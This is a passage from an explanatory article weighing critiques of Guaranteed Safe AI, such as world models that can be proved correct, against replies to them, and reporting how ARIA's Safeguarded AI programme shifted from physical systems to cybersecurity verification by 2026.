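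For harder systems, this approach depends on whether anyone can find a range that is both true and narrow enough to use. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that this is feasible "risible", and adds that nobody would need runtime monitoring if they had a guarantee. The second point is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model is correct, and runtime monitoring checks whether it still is.

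Dickson also argues that a prover would need far more data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. The defence answers that a model with ranges can start from incomplete data. This works for the block, because the engineer can use the highest possible launch speed, but it works badly for chaotic motion, such as a creature tumbling over its own limbs. The defence accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood systems that chaos doesn't dominate.

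Dickson points out that the proofs for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software, not the physical landing. The defence responds with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The defence acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the error of the spring model. The example therefore shows that a simple contact model can be useful, which few people would dispute, but not that it can support a guarantee.

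In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality, and that he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Defenders of the approach reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down where other people can check them. That is an advantage over a simulator whose friction coefficient sits unnoticed in a settings file, although the written assumptions may still be false.

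Hatfield-Dodds thinks, for example, that proving a DNA sequence is harmless to people is far beyond current science. The proposed alternative is to check only whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, and to reject the sequence if one could. This would also block some useful gene therapies, just as the robot misses many points by using the safe launch speed.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include a probability, so a proof might establish that failures stay below a stated rate. The engineer then needs evidence for the probabilities as well as the ranges.

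Finally, Dickson expects that any guarantees would be short-lived. The defence argues that short guarantees could be enough if the system has a cautious backup controller. The verifier would check only that, after the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it couldn't, the backup would take over at once. For a walking robot, though, somebody would have to prove that the backup can stop it from falling, which is itself a difficult contact problem.

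### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on it. The programme originally planned to show that AI could manage physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a separate team to develop AI for the task. The programme cancelled that part and put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects would run to completion.

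The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. ARIA also takes proposals for a few more projects in quarterly cycles, and the current one closes on 31 October 2026. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, but he remains a technical adviser.

The stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failed attempt to model a physical system, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about world models. It does leave their main objection largely untested. Software is also easier to model, because its rules are written down.

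Some of the remaining work could still help people who build simulators. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wants a common language for models that mix continuous motion with discrete control. The language would handle both probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, as when a friction coefficient is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The plan lists robots working around people as a possible later application, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
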